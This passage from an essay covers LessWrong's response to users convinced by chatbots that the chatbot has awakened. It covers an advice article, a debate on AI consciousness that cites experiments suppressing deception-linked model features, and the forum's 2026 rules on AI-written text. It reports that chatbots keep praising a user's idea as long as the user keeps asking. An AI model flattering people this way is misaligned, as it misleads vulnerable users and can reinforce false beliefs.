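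The article also advises readers to write up their idea in a few sentences without AI help and show it to other people, and it ends by inviting them to stay on the forum. Giving readers something to do may work better than a rebuttal alone, because the chatbot will keep praising the idea as long as the user keeps asking about it.

Commenters disagreed mainly about consciousness. A researcher at AE Studio described unpublished experiments in which suppressing features linked to deception inside a model made it claim to have experiences. JustisMills welcomed the result as a sign that models making such claims are not lying, and agreed that they might be conscious in some way. The article's narrower point still holds, since even if a chatbot were conscious, one user's conversation would be unlikely to have woken it up.

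LessWrong is also more open about what it rejects than it was in 2010. Its *Moderation Log* shows rejected posts with a reason, such as heavy reliance on AI-written text.

In March 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on AI-written text. Authors must now put such text in labelled blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on an AI-detection test. The moderators extended this check from new users to established ones, admitting that they had treated established users very inconsistently. They also said they would lower the score that triggers rejection. They argued that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks, and that a chatbot's text cannot be such testimony. Some established authors objected that the rules seemed to cover posts they had dictated and then cleaned up with AI, and the moderators replied that light editing was fine.

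These rules suppress posts, but openly and for stated reasons that people can dispute. They spare other readers many similar posts without labeling any idea as forbidden. They do little for the person who wrote the post, who learns that the forum rejects chatbot prose but may still believe the chatbot is awake. It is unclear how many of these users have changed their minds.

LessWrong could test the effect of JustisMills's article by sending it to half of the rejected users and a brief rejection notice to the other half. It could direct anyone who seems to be in crisis to medical help, and ask everyone a month later what they believe and how they are sleeping. At the 2025 rate, the trial would reach 200 people within three weeks. Reaching the same number of people who fear acausal extortion, at one new user a month, would take more than 16 years.
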